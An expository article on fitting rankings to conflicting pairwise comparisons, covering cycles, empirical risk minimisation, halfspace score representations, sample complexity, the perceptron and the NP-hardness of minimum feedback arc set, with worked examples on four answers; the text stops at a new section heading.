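# Learning rankings from conflicting pairwise comparisons: halfspace representations and the hardness of finding the best fit

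## Pairwise comparisons and the problem of fitting a ranking to them

Learning to rank from pairwise comparisons means ordering a set of items from best to worst when the only data are judgements that one item is better than another. In a typical case, people compare candidate answers to a question two at a time and pick the better one, and a researcher wants a single ordering of all the answers that agrees with as many of those picks as possible. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million such judgements in *LFQA-HP-1M*, covering about 300,000 questions that call for long answers. Some came from people who compared two answers side by side, and others came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher score.

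Pairwise judgements can conflict. If the data contain "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", no ordering agrees with all three. Ailon (2018), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, states the resulting problem as ordering n items while disagreeing with as few of the pairwise labels as possible. This is easy when the judgements are consistent but NP-hard when they conflict, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every input.

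### Comparisons, tournaments and rankings

A *comparison* is one observed judgement that item i is better than item j, written i ≻ j. A *preference relation* is a rule that picks the better item in each pair. If it gives exactly one answer for every pair, it is a *tournament*, named after the competition in which every player meets every other player once. One can draw a tournament as a directed graph with a point for each item and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. A *cycle* is a chain of preferences that leads back to its starting point, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A. A *ranking* is a preference relation that orders all the items and so has no cycles.

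Sorting items by numerical scores gives a ranking, and any ranking can be produced this way, for instance by giving four items the scores 4, 3, 2, 1 from first to last. This is also why a ranking can be written as a halfspace, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. *A review on instance ranking problems in statistical learning* (Werner, 2020) surveys the setting in which every training item already has a value, such as a relevance grade for a document. Comparisons derived from such values cannot form a cycle, because numbers are ordered. In the problem considered here, the data are the comparisons themselves, which may not come from any set of values.

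Take four answers, A, B, C and D, and suppose that people report

A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, A ≻ D, B ≻ D, C ≻ D.

The first three comparisons form a cycle, and all three items in it beat D. Four items make six pairs, so these six comparisons are a complete tournament. There are 2⁶ = 64 tournaments on four items but only 4! = 24 rankings, so 40 of the tournaments, including this one, match no ranking.

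Every ranking must violate at least one of the six comparisons. A ranking that agrees with A ≻ B and B ≻ C has to place A above C, and that contradicts C ≻ A. To see how well a ranking can do, begin with the six that put D last:

| Ranking, best first | Comparisons it violates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C ≻ A | 1 |
| B, C, A, D | A ≻ B | 1 |
| C, A, B, D | B ≻ C | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | C ≻ A, B ≻ C | 2 |
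| B, A, C, D | A ≻ B, C ≻ A | 2 |
| C, B, A, D | B ≻ C, A ≻ B | 2 |

Moving D up adds one violation for each answer that D passes, so no other ranking has fewer than two violations. The minimum is therefore one, and three rankings reach it. They have only D's last place in common, and each puts a different answer first.

### Measuring how well a ranking fits

Learning theory treats a ranking as a classifier that takes a pair of items and outputs the one it ranks higher. The *0–1 loss* of a classifier on a comparison is 0 if it picks the same item as the person did and 1 otherwise. The *sample error* is the average loss on the observed comparisons, which is the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. For the ranking A, B, C, D, it is 1/6. The *true error* is the expected loss on the next comparison, which is the probability that the classifier gets it wrong when both the pair and the person's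 answer come from the same source as the sample.

Sample error and true error can differ a good deal. Suppose that all six pairs are equally likely to come up, and that everybody gives the answers listed above except on the pair {A, C}, where only 60% of people prefer C. Someone who collects one comparison per pair may well observe the running example, in which three rankings tie at a sample error of 1/6. Their true errors differ, however. The ranking A, B, C, D is wrong only on {A, C}, 60% of the time, so its true error is 0.6/6 = 0.10. The ranking B, C, A, D is always wrong on {A, B} and wrong on {A, C} 40% of the time, so its true error is 1.4/6, or about 0.23. The ranking C, A, B, D has the same true error of about 0.23.

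*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses, from a fixed class of hypotheses, one with the smallest sample error. With the 24 rankings as the class, ERM on the running example returns one of the three tied rankings. The six comparisons provide no basis for choosing the right one, but a larger sample would.

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) distinguishes two cases. In the *realisable case*, some hypothesis in the class agrees with every observation. The running example becomes realisable if C ≻ A is removed, since the ranking A, B, C, D satisfies the remaining five comparisons. The *agnostic case* does not assume that such a hypothesis exists. An error near zero may then be impossible, so the learner's error is compared with the smallest true error in the class. For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability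 at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose true error exceeds that minimum by at most ε. In the example with the 60% split, the smallest error is 0.10 and the next best rankings have error 0.23, so a learner with ε = 0.05 must find A, B, C, D.

A *proper* learner must return a member of the class, in this case a ranking, while an *improper* learner may return any predictor. In the running example, an improper learner can memorise the results of the six comparisons, including the cycle, and make no errors on the sample. Its true error under the 60% split is 0.4/6, about 0.07, which is lower than any ranking can achieve. This makes it better for predicting the next comparison, but it doesn't help someone decide which answer to publish, because A loses to C, C to B and B to A.

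Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, study how many more rounds a learner needs when it must propose a genuine ranking. In each round, the learner proposes an order of n items, and a user replies with one pair that the proposal supposedly has the wrong way round. Up to k of these replies may be false. If the learner could answer each pair separately, by a weighted majority vote over the possible rankings, it would need at most on the order of n log n + k rounds. A learner that must propose a genuine ranking every time needs on the order of n log n + nk. Each false reply therefore adds about n rounds instead of a constant number, and the proof that this increase is unavoidable uses a cycle like the one above, extended to n items.

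### The number of comparisons and the computing time

Fitting a ranking requires data and computation, and the two requirements are very different. The learner must see enough comparisons that a good fit to the sample is also a good fit to the source, and must then have enough time to find a good fit.

A short argument in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bounds the amount of data. Fix one ranking and draw m independent comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the ranking's sample error differs from its true error by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²). There are n! rankings, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most n! times as large. If every sample error lies within ε/2 of the corresponding true error, the ranking that looks best on the sample is within ε of the best in truth. Setting t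 = ε/2 and solving for m gives a sufficient number of comparisons:

m ≥ 2·ln(2·n!/δ) / ε².

The formula depends on the number of rankings only through its logarithm, which grows roughly like n log n. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 1,374 comparisons for four items and about 73,500 for 100 items, although the number of rankings rises from 24 to about 10¹⁵⁸. Conflict increases the number of comparisons needed, but not prohibitively. In the realisable case, a similar argument gives ln(n!/δ)/ε, or about 3,700 comparisons for 100 items.

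This argument gives no method for finding the best ranking. With four items, one can list all 24 rankings. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The number of rankings does not by itself make the problem hard, because a faster method might exist. Sorting a list of n numbers also means choosing one of n! orders, but merge sort does it in about n log n steps.

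Computer scientists generally consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³, bounds its number of steps up to a constant factor. Doubling the input size multiplies that bound by a constant, whereas an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps does twice as much work for each additional item. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not one can find it that fast. "Is there a ranking that violates at most ten of these comparisons?" belongs to NP because one can check a proposed ranking by counting the comparisons it violates. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproven. NP-hardness concerns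 the worst inputs as n grows, so many particular inputs, including the running example, can still be easy.

When the best ranking is too hard to find, an algorithm can instead look for one that is nearly as good. An algorithm has *approximation factor* c if the ranking it returns never violates more than c times as many comparisons as the best ranking. In the running example, the best ranking violates one comparison, so an algorithm with factor 2 may return any of the 9 rankings, out of 24, that violate one or two. This requirement is demanding when the best ranking violates very few comparisons. If some ranking violates none, an algorithm with any finite factor must return one that violates none.

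The difference between the number of examples a learner needs and the computing time it needs is clearest when the realisable and agnostic cases are compared. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe that the same classes are learnable in both cases if one counts only examples, but that computing time differs immensely. For many common classes, ERM takes polynomial time when some hypothesis fits perfectly and is NP-hard when none does. Collecting more comparisons does not help. A learner who has an answer for every pair knows the whole tournament but still faces an NP-hard search. Ailon illustrates this with an imaginary learner who queries all the pairs and then finds that the exact solver cannot cope with large inputs.

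### Where conflicting comparisons come from

People make mistakes and change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The group was small, but the result suggests that much of the conflict in such data would remain even if one person supplied all of it.

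Comparisons also conflict because different people want different things. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On a scale that allowed ties, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Carelessness alone can cause such a reversal only when both members of one group make a mistake on the same item.

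Opposite answers on a single pair are a mild sort of conflict. Any ranking has to contradict one side, and siding with the majority keeps the damage as small as possible. The trouble is that the majorities may not fit together, even when every individual is perfectly consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in an essay of 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. Suppose three voters rank the four answers as follows:

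- voter 1: A, B, C, D
- voter 2: B, C, A, D
- voter 3: C, A, B, D

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Everyone puts D last. The majority preferences match the running example, though no voter holds a cyclic preference. The best rankings contradict four of the 18 pairwise votes. Siding with the majority on every pair would contradict only three, but no ranking can do that.

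One person's preferences can also form a cycle when items differ in several respects and no single score determines the choice. The experiment in *Transitivity in health utility measurement* offered students alternatives that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the number of days with migraine each week. The designers set the values so that anyone who always prefers the alternative that wins on more attributes will have cyclic preferences. This is Condorcet's mechanism, with attributes in place of voters. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three attributes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the common places where cycles appear among AI answers include near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, and subjective tasks with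 several defensible best answers.

The meaning of the best-fitting ranking depends on why the comparisons conflict, even though the cause doesn't change the number of disagreements. If the conflicts are mistakes about a real order, the best fit is an estimate of that order. If they reflect different tastes, there may be no real order to estimate, and the best fit is a compromise between those tastes.

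How often cycles occur depends on whether the preferences belong to one individual or to a majority. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025), a review of preference-testing methods, reports that violations of transitivity (the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) are relatively scarce in human and animal data. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's own ranking is consistent. If three voters each pick an order of three items at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle, and more items create more chances for one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three labellers, whose rankings follow a standard probabilistic model of choice, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in a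 power of the number of responses. Real labellers may have more similar tastes than that model allows, which would make cycles rarer, but a single cycle anywhere among the items puts a data set in the agnostic case.

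## Writing a ranking as a halfspace, and fitting it when comparisons agree

If every item has a score, you can tell which of two items is better by subtracting one score from the other. This difference is the weighted sum that makes a ranking a halfspace.

### Scores and difference vectors

Give each item i a score s_i and collect the scores in a vector s = (s_1, …, s_n). Write e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The vector that stands for the pair (i, j) is the difference e_i − e_j, which has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Weighting its coordinates by the scores gives

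s·(e_i − e_j) = s_i − s_j,

and this is positive exactly when i has the higher score. With the scores 4, 3, 2, 1 for the answers A, B, C, D, the pair (A, C) becomes (1, 0, −1, 0) and the sum is 4 − 2 = 2, so A ranks above C. The ranking is therefore a halfspace whose inputs are difference vectors and whose weights are the scores.

Halfspaces in general may add a constant b to the weighted sum, but a ranking doesn't need one. Swapping the two items turns the difference vector x into −x, so the answer must flip. If s·x + b is positive and −s·x + b is negative, subtracting the second from the first shows that 2s·x is positive, so s·x already has the right sign without b. A large constant can also produce contradictory answers. With b = 3, the rule above would rank A above C (2 + 3 > 0) and also C above A (−2 + 3 > 0).

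Many score vectors give the same ranking. For example, scores of 100, 3, 2, 1 sort the answers in the same order as 4, 3, 2, 1. Alon and colleagues use a geometric picture of this that goes back to Richard Stanley in 1981. If we shift and rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, each score vector is a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. The points where two given items tie form a flat slice through the cube, and together these slices cut it into n! cells, one for each ranking. The cells have equal volume because renaming the items maps any cell onto any other. With two items, the cube is a square, and its diagonal cuts it into two triangles.

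Each comparison rules out half of the cube. In the running example, A ≻ B leaves 12 of the 24 cells. Adding B ≻ C leaves the four in which A, B and C come in that order, with D in any position, and then adding C ≻ A leaves none.

The region consistent with a set of comparisons is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Alon and colleagues use this in their game of proposed rankings and corrections. If all the corrections are true, the learner can propose the ranking at the remaining region's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any halfspace containing the centre of gravity of a convex body also contains at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its volume. Each correction rules out a halfspace containing the centre of gravity, so it eliminates at least that fraction of the remaining volume. The region never becomes smaller than one cell,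 so the learner receives at most 793 corrections for 100 items. The method always proposes a genuine ranking because the average of many score vectors is also a score vector, whereas a majority vote taken pair by pair may not produce a ranking.

### Which comparisons some ranking can satisfy

Suppose that scores existed for the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A. Each of the three difference vectors would then have a positive weighted sum. But the vectors add up to zero:

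(e_A − e_B) + (e_B − e_C) + (e_C − e_A) = 0,

since each item appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Three positive numbers would have to total s·0 = 0, which is impossible. The same cancellation happens around a cycle of any length. It also bounds how badly scores must fail: Ailon uses it to show that if every winner is supposed to lead by at least one point, the shortfalls around a cycle of three total at least three points.

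If the comparisons contain no cycle, scores always exist. To find them, we start at any item and repeatedly move to one that beats the current item. Returning to an earlier item would complete a cycle, so the walk must end at an item that nothing beats. We give this item the score n and remove it. The remaining comparisons still have no cycle, so the same walk finds an item that is unbeaten among those left, which gets the score n − 1. Repeating this until no items remain gives every winner a higher score than its loser.

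A set of comparisons is thus realisable by rankings exactly when it contains no cycle. In a complete tournament, checking for cycles of three items is enough, because the comparison between any two non-neighbouring items on a longer cycle closes a shorter one. When some pairs are missing, this check can miss longer cycles. For example, a hundred comparisons can form one cycle through a hundred items even though every smaller selection of them is consistent.

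### Scores computed from features

A separate score for each item gives no information about an item that nobody has compared. To rank new items, a learner can describe each item i by a list of d numerical *features*, φ(i), and compute its score from them as s_i = w·φ(i), with one weight for each feature. The difference between two scores is then

s_i − s_j = w·(φ(i) − φ(j)),

which is again a halfspace without a constant, now acting on differences between feature vectors. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study this model, with features between 0 and 1 and non-negative weights that add up to 1. Setting φ(i) = e_i brings back one free score per item.

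Suppose that the four answers have the following features.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

The weights w = (1, 1) produce the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. They also rank a fifth answer, E, which has accuracy 1 and clarity 4 and hasn't been compared with any other answer. Its score of 5 puts it first. Alon and colleagues give the example of restaurants described by price, distance, cuisine and ambience. A few coefficients rank any number of restaurants, including new ones, and give some indication of how much each feature matters to the user.

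Scoring items by weighted features makes some rankings impossible. A differs from B by (2, −1), and C differs from D by the same amount. Any weights that place A above B therefore also place C above D, so no weights produce the ranking A, B, D, C. With two features, as the weight vector turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when the vector passes a direction in which two items tie. Each pair ties in two opposite directions, so n items have at most n(n − 1) rankings. For four items the limit is 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and these answers allow only 8 because some of their differences are parallel. For 100 items the limit is 9,900 out of about 10¹⁵⁸.

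Scoring items by their features therefore makes fewer sets of comparisons realisable. The comparisons A ≻ B and D ≻ C contain no cycle, but their difference vectors, (2, −1) and (−2, 1), add up to zero, so no weights satisfy both, for the same reason that none satisfy a cycle. More generally, Paul Gordan's theorem of 1873 implies that no weights satisfy all the comparisons if and only if some combination of the difference vectors, with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. With one free score per item, every such combination contains a cycle, but with features some do not. A consistent person can therefore produce data that no weights fit if the features omit something that matters to them.

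### Pair features that allow cycles

A halfspace applied to pairs does not always produce a ranking. The rules above do because they represent each pair as the difference between its two items' vectors.

Ailon considers a learner that gives the classifier the two feature vectors side by side instead of subtracting them. This change alone doesn't let a linear rule represent any new rankings. Suppose a·φ(i) + b·φ(j) is positive for the pair (i, j), and the sum becomes negative when the items are swapped. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives (a − b)·(φ(i) − φ(j)), which must be positive, so the rule orders i and j the same way as the ranking with weights a − b.

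Multiplying features of one item by features of the other does make cycles possible. Place three answers on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2).

One rule for comparing two points u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂) prefers u to v when q(u, v) = u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ is positive. Swapping u and v reverses the sign of q, so the rule never prefers both u to v and v to u. Geometrically, q is positive when the shorter turn from u to v is anticlockwise. It equals √3/2 for each of the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), so the rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

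The running example can be matched in full by adding one more pair feature, r(u, v), the difference in quality between u and v. Suppose D is at the centre of the circle and has a quality score of 0, while A, B and C each have a score of 1. The sign of r + q then matches all six comparisons, because r is 0 for pairs among A, B and C, which leaves the sign of q to determine the result, and q is 0 for pairs that include D, which leaves the sign of r. This homogeneous halfspace with two weights makes no errors on the sample, but a learner that fits it is improper.

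### The number of comparisons, revisited

Counting rankings gave a sample size that grows like n log n. A sharper measure of a class's flexibility is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Here an input is a pair of items, and its label is the winner. Ailon states that the VC dimension of the rankings of n items is n − 1, and both the upper and lower bounds follow from the cycle argument.

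The lower bound follows from the n − 1 pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, …, {n − 1, n}. They form a chain, so arrows along them cannot close a cycle whichever way they point. Each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible patterns of winners therefore agrees with some ranking. For the upper bound, any n different pairs must contain a loop, because a graph on n points without one has at most n − 1 edges. If the arrows all point the same way around that loop, no ranking agrees with them. With four items, each of the eight patterns of answers to AB, BC and CD agrees with some ranking, but any four pairs have at least one pattern that no ranking agrees with.

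For 100 items the VC dimension is 99, whereas counting the rankings gives only an upper bound of log₂(100!), or about 525. Homogeneous halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d, so the class of rankings that d features can express has VC dimension at most d, no matter how many items there are. A learner therefore needs at least n − 1 features to express every ranking of n items.

A standard theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook turns VC dimension into sample size. In the agnostic case, up to a constant factor, a learner that minimises the sample error needs

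(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²

comparisons. That is about n/ε² for free scores when δ is fixed, and about d/ε² for features.

A small ε can still leave items far from where they belong. Ailon makes this point with an inequality due to Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham. The total number of places that items move between two rankings is at least the number of reversed pairs and at most twice that number. Suppose a true ranking of 100 items exists and all 4,950 pairs are equally likely. A ranking with an error of 10% reverses 495 pairs, so the average item is about 5 to 10 places out. To keep the average displacement constant as the list grows, ε has to shrink like 1/n. The number of comparisons in the bound then exceeds the number of pairs, so the bound gives no reason to expect a random sample to do better than comparing every pair.

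For the realisable case, where 1/ε takes the place of 1/ε², Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, collect the known bounds. Any learner that outputs a hypothesis in agreement with the whole sample needs at most on the order of

(VC dimension · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For some classes, the factor log(1/ε) is unavoidable if the learner may pick any hypothesis that fits. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it with a more careful learner, which takes a majority vote among several classifiers.

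Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) show in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a much simpler vote is enough. Their method splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits a classifier perfectly to each, and takes a majority vote on each new input. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, and they prove this is rare enough that a sample of size (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε suffices, up to a constant factor. The constant in their proof is 10⁷, so the result describes how the sample size grows but doesn't help in choosing one.

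Such a vote is awkward for someone who wants a ranking, because the majority of three rankings can be cyclic, as it is for Condorcet's three voters. Bousquet and colleagues show that a proper learner can achieve the same rate for halfspaces. Their learner is the support vector machine, which chooses the halfspace that fits the sample with the widest gap to the nearest example. Their result settled a question that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis raised in 1974.

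All these bounds assume that the comparisons are independent, which is reasonable if the list of items is fixed and each comparison concerns a freshly drawn pair. But if the items are a random sample and the learner has to rank new ones, two comparisons that share an item are correlated. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee that allows for this correlation, in a model with noisy answers and normally distributed features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires about d/ε² items and, for N items, about dN/ε² comparisons, where ε measures the error in the weights up to scale. In practice, a learner therefore cannot make up for too few items by comparing the same ones repeatedly.

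### Finding a ranking that fits

When the comparisons contain no cycle, *topological sorting* finds a ranking that satisfies them all. It is an efficient version of the walk to an unbeaten item. The algorithm first counts how many comparisons each item has lost. It places an item with a count of zero at the top of the ranking and lowers the counts of the items that lost to it. It repeats this with the remaining items, filling the ranking from top to bottom. It handles each item and each comparison once, so its running time is proportional to the number of items plus the number of comparisons.

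If we remove C ≻ A from the running example, A has no losses, so the algorithm places it first. Once A is removed, B has no losses and goes next, followed by C and then D, which gives the ranking A, B, C, D. If we put C ≻ A back, the algorithm stops before placing anything, because every answer has lost at least once. This proves that a cycle exists, and we can find it by starting at any answer and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. But the algorithm has no way to decide which comparison to discard.

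With features, the learner needs weights w for which w·x > 0 for the difference vector x of every comparison, with the winner first. Multiplying w by a large enough number turns each of these conditions into w·x ≥ 1. The task is then a *linear program*, a problem in which one looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually while making some linear quantity as large or small as possible. For the five consistent comparisons and the features in the table above, the inequalities are

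2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, 3w₁ ≥ 1, w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1,

where the first covers both A ≻ B and C ≻ D. The weights (1, 1) satisfy all of them, the first two with equality.

Linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in that method also depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the results OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 included a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes this dependence.

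The *perceptron*, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, solves the same problem without a linear-programming solver. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the comparisons one by one. Whenever w·x is zero or negative, it adds x to w. The first pass on the example goes as follows.

| Comparison | Difference x | w before | w·x | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −1) |
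| B ≻ C | (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | −4 | (1, 1) |
| A ≻ D | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) |
| B ≻ D | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) |
| C ≻ D | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |

A second pass finds no mistakes, and the algorithm stops with w = (1, 1) after two updates.

The algorithm always stops if some weights fit every comparison. To see why, suppose that a vector u of length 1 satisfies u·x ≥ γ for every comparison, where γ is a positive number, and that no difference vector is longer than R. Each update raises u·w by at least γ, so after k updates u·w is at least kγ. Each update also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because the algorithm updates only when w·x is not positive. After k updates the length of w is therefore at most R√k. Since u·w cannot exceed the length of w, kγ ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ R²/γ². In the example, R² = 9 and the largest possible γ² is 1/2, so the bound is 18 updates.

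The bound is useful only if γ is not too small, which is never a problem when each item has its own free score. Evenly spaced scores, scaled to length 1, give k ≤ n(n² − 1)/6, which is 10 updates for four items and 166,650 for 100. With features, two items can differ so little in the direction that determines the ranking that γ is exponentially small in the number of digits in the features. The perceptron may then take exponentially many steps, but linear programming algorithms still finish in polynomial time.

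### Predicting choices without recovering the weights

Fast fitting and a modest sample size together make noise-free comparisons easy to learn from. Ge and colleagues state this as their first theorem. If a linear scoring rule with d features determines every answer, a learner can find, in polynomial time and from on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

comparisons, a rule that predicts new comparisons with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The new comparisons must come from the same source as the sample, but that source can be anything. Ge and colleagues credit the sample size to a 1989 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. By the account of Bousquet and colleagues, the bound from that period, which holds for any halfspace that fits, has the extra factor log(1/ε). The rate in the theorem is nevertheless correct, since the support vector machine attains it and runs in polynomial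 time.

A learner can predict comparisons well without finding the right weights. In the worked example, the five comparisons hold whenever neither feature has more than twice the weight of the other. If the weights add up to 1, the weight on accuracy can be anything between 1/3 and 2/3. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of the four original answers, but it can affect where the fifth answer, E, ranks. The weights (1, 1) place E first, while (5, 3) place A above E, with scores of 18 and 17.

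More data from the same source may not narrow the range. Ge and colleagues prove this by considering comparisons in which one option is better than the other on every feature. Since the weights cannot be negative, the better option always wins, so the answers carry no information about the weights. Someone who cares only about accuracy would give the same answers as someone who cares only about clarity. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 away from one of them, however large the sample. Every set of non-negative weights still predicts perfectly on this source. Inaccurate weights can cause wrong predictions only when the learner applies them to a different kind of pair, such as A and B, where one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer.

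Noise of a known form can help here, because the learner can infer the size of the better option's lead from how often it wins. Without noise, the learner can still recover the weights if it can choose which pairs to compare. Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that tracks the weights still compatible with the answers and constructs each new pair so that either answer eliminates a good part of them. With two features, this is a binary search. A pair that differs by (1, −1) shows whether the weight on accuracy is above or below 1/2. If it is above, a pair that differs by (1, −3) shows whether it is above 3/4. Ten such questions confine the weight to an interval of length 1/1024. With d features, the algorithm needs on the order of d·log(√d/ε) questions to bring the estimated weights within ε of the true ones. It also needs to construct items with almost exactly the specified features, which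 is much easier for a table of attributes than for a written answer.

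## Why the best-fitting ranking is hard to find when comparisons conflict

Topological sorting stops at a cycle because it has no rule for choosing which comparison to discard. Finding the smallest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle is the *minimum feedback arc set* problem on directed graphs, so theorems about that problem apply directly to ERM over rankings.

### Violated comparisons as arrows to remove

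Each comparison i ≻ j becomes an arrow from i to j, with a separate arrow for each repetition. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and the problem is to find the smallest one.

The comparisons that any ranking violates form a feedback arc set, because the ones it satisfies cannot form a cycle. Conversely, if we remove any feedback arc set, topological sorting finds a ranking that satisfies all the remaining comparisons and so violates at most the removed ones. The smallest number of violations therefore equals the size of the smallest feedback arc set. In the running example, both numbers are one, and removing C ≻ A gives the ranking A, B, C, D.

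Any directed graph can be read as a data set in which each arrow is a comparison. An algorithm that always found the best-fitting ranking would therefore solve minimum feedback arc set on every directed graph.

Reversing the arrows in a smallest feedback arc set eliminates all cycles, just as removing them does. Once they are removed, topological sorting gives a ranking. Every removed arrow must point up this ranking, because any that pointed down could have been kept, giving a smaller set, so they all point down once reversed. The size of the set is therefore also the smallest number of judgements that people would have to change to make the data consistent.

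When people give opposite answers on the same pair, only the margin of the majority affects which ranking is best. Seven judgements that i ≻ j and three that j ≻ i have the same effect as four arrows from i to j.

*Maximum acyclic subgraph* is the same problem stated as maximizing the number of comparisons a ranking satisfies. The two versions have the same best rankings, but any other ranking can have very different approximation factors in each. Suppose the best ranking violates 10 of 1,000 comparisons. A ranking that violates 500 satisfies just over 1/2 as many comparisons as the best ranking, but violates 50 times as many.

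### Finding the exact optimum

An exact algorithm can avoid checking every ranking by finding the fewest violations possible for each set of items, starting with the smallest sets. Placing an item last in a set violates every comparison it won against the others in the set. For each possible last item, the algorithm adds the number of those wins to the minimum already found for the set without that item, then keeps the smallest total. Twenty items have about a million subsets, so a computer finishes in about a second instead of the 77 years needed to check every ranking. But the number of subsets doubles with each new item, and 100 items have about 10³⁰.

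Richard Karp showed in 1972 that a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist, by including feedback arc set in a list of 21 problems that are all NP-hard. His proof starts from *vertex cover*, another problem on the list. Given points joined by lines, vertex cover asks for the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every line. Karp's reduction turns such a drawing into comparisons:

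- for each point v, create two items, v₁ and v₂, and the comparison v₁ ≻ v₂;
- for each line between u and v, add the comparisons u₂ ≻ v₁ and v₂ ≻ u₁.

Each line then produces the cycle u₁ ≻ u₂ ≻ v₁ ≻ v₂ ≻ u₁. The best ranking violates exactly as many comparisons as there are points in the smallest vertex cover.

Given a vertex cover, we can remove every cycle by dropping one comparison, v₁ ≻ v₂, for each point v in the cover. Any cycle that remained would have to contain u₁ ≻ u₂ ≻ v₁ ≻ v₂ for some line between u and v. Neither u nor v would then be in the cover, which is impossible because a vertex cover contains at least one end of every line.

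Any set of k comparisons whose removal leaves no cycle can be turned into a vertex cover of at most k points. If the set includes a comparison of the form u₂ ≻ v₁, we replace it with v₁ ≻ v₂. This still breaks every cycle that passes through u₂ ≻ v₁, because v₁ beats only v₂ and the cycle must continue through v₁ ≻ v₂. After all the replacements, the set contains at most k comparisons, each of which belongs to a single point. Since removing them breaks the cycle of every line, the set contains the comparison belonging to at least one end of every line, so the corresponding points form a vertex cover.

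For a triangle with corners P, Q and R, the smallest vertex cover has two points. The reduction turns the triangle into six items and nine comparisons, and the ranking P₂, Q₂, R₁, R₂, P₁, Q₁ violates only P₁ ≻ P₂ and Q₁ ≻ Q₂. An algorithm that found the best-fitting ranking for every input could also be used to solve vertex cover, and therefore every problem in NP.

Finding the best-fitting ranking remains NP-hard when no item appears in more than three comparisons, as Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra note in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* (2008). Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements is also NP-hard when the comparisons come from just four judges, each of whom is consistent and submits a complete ranking.

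### Comparing every pair

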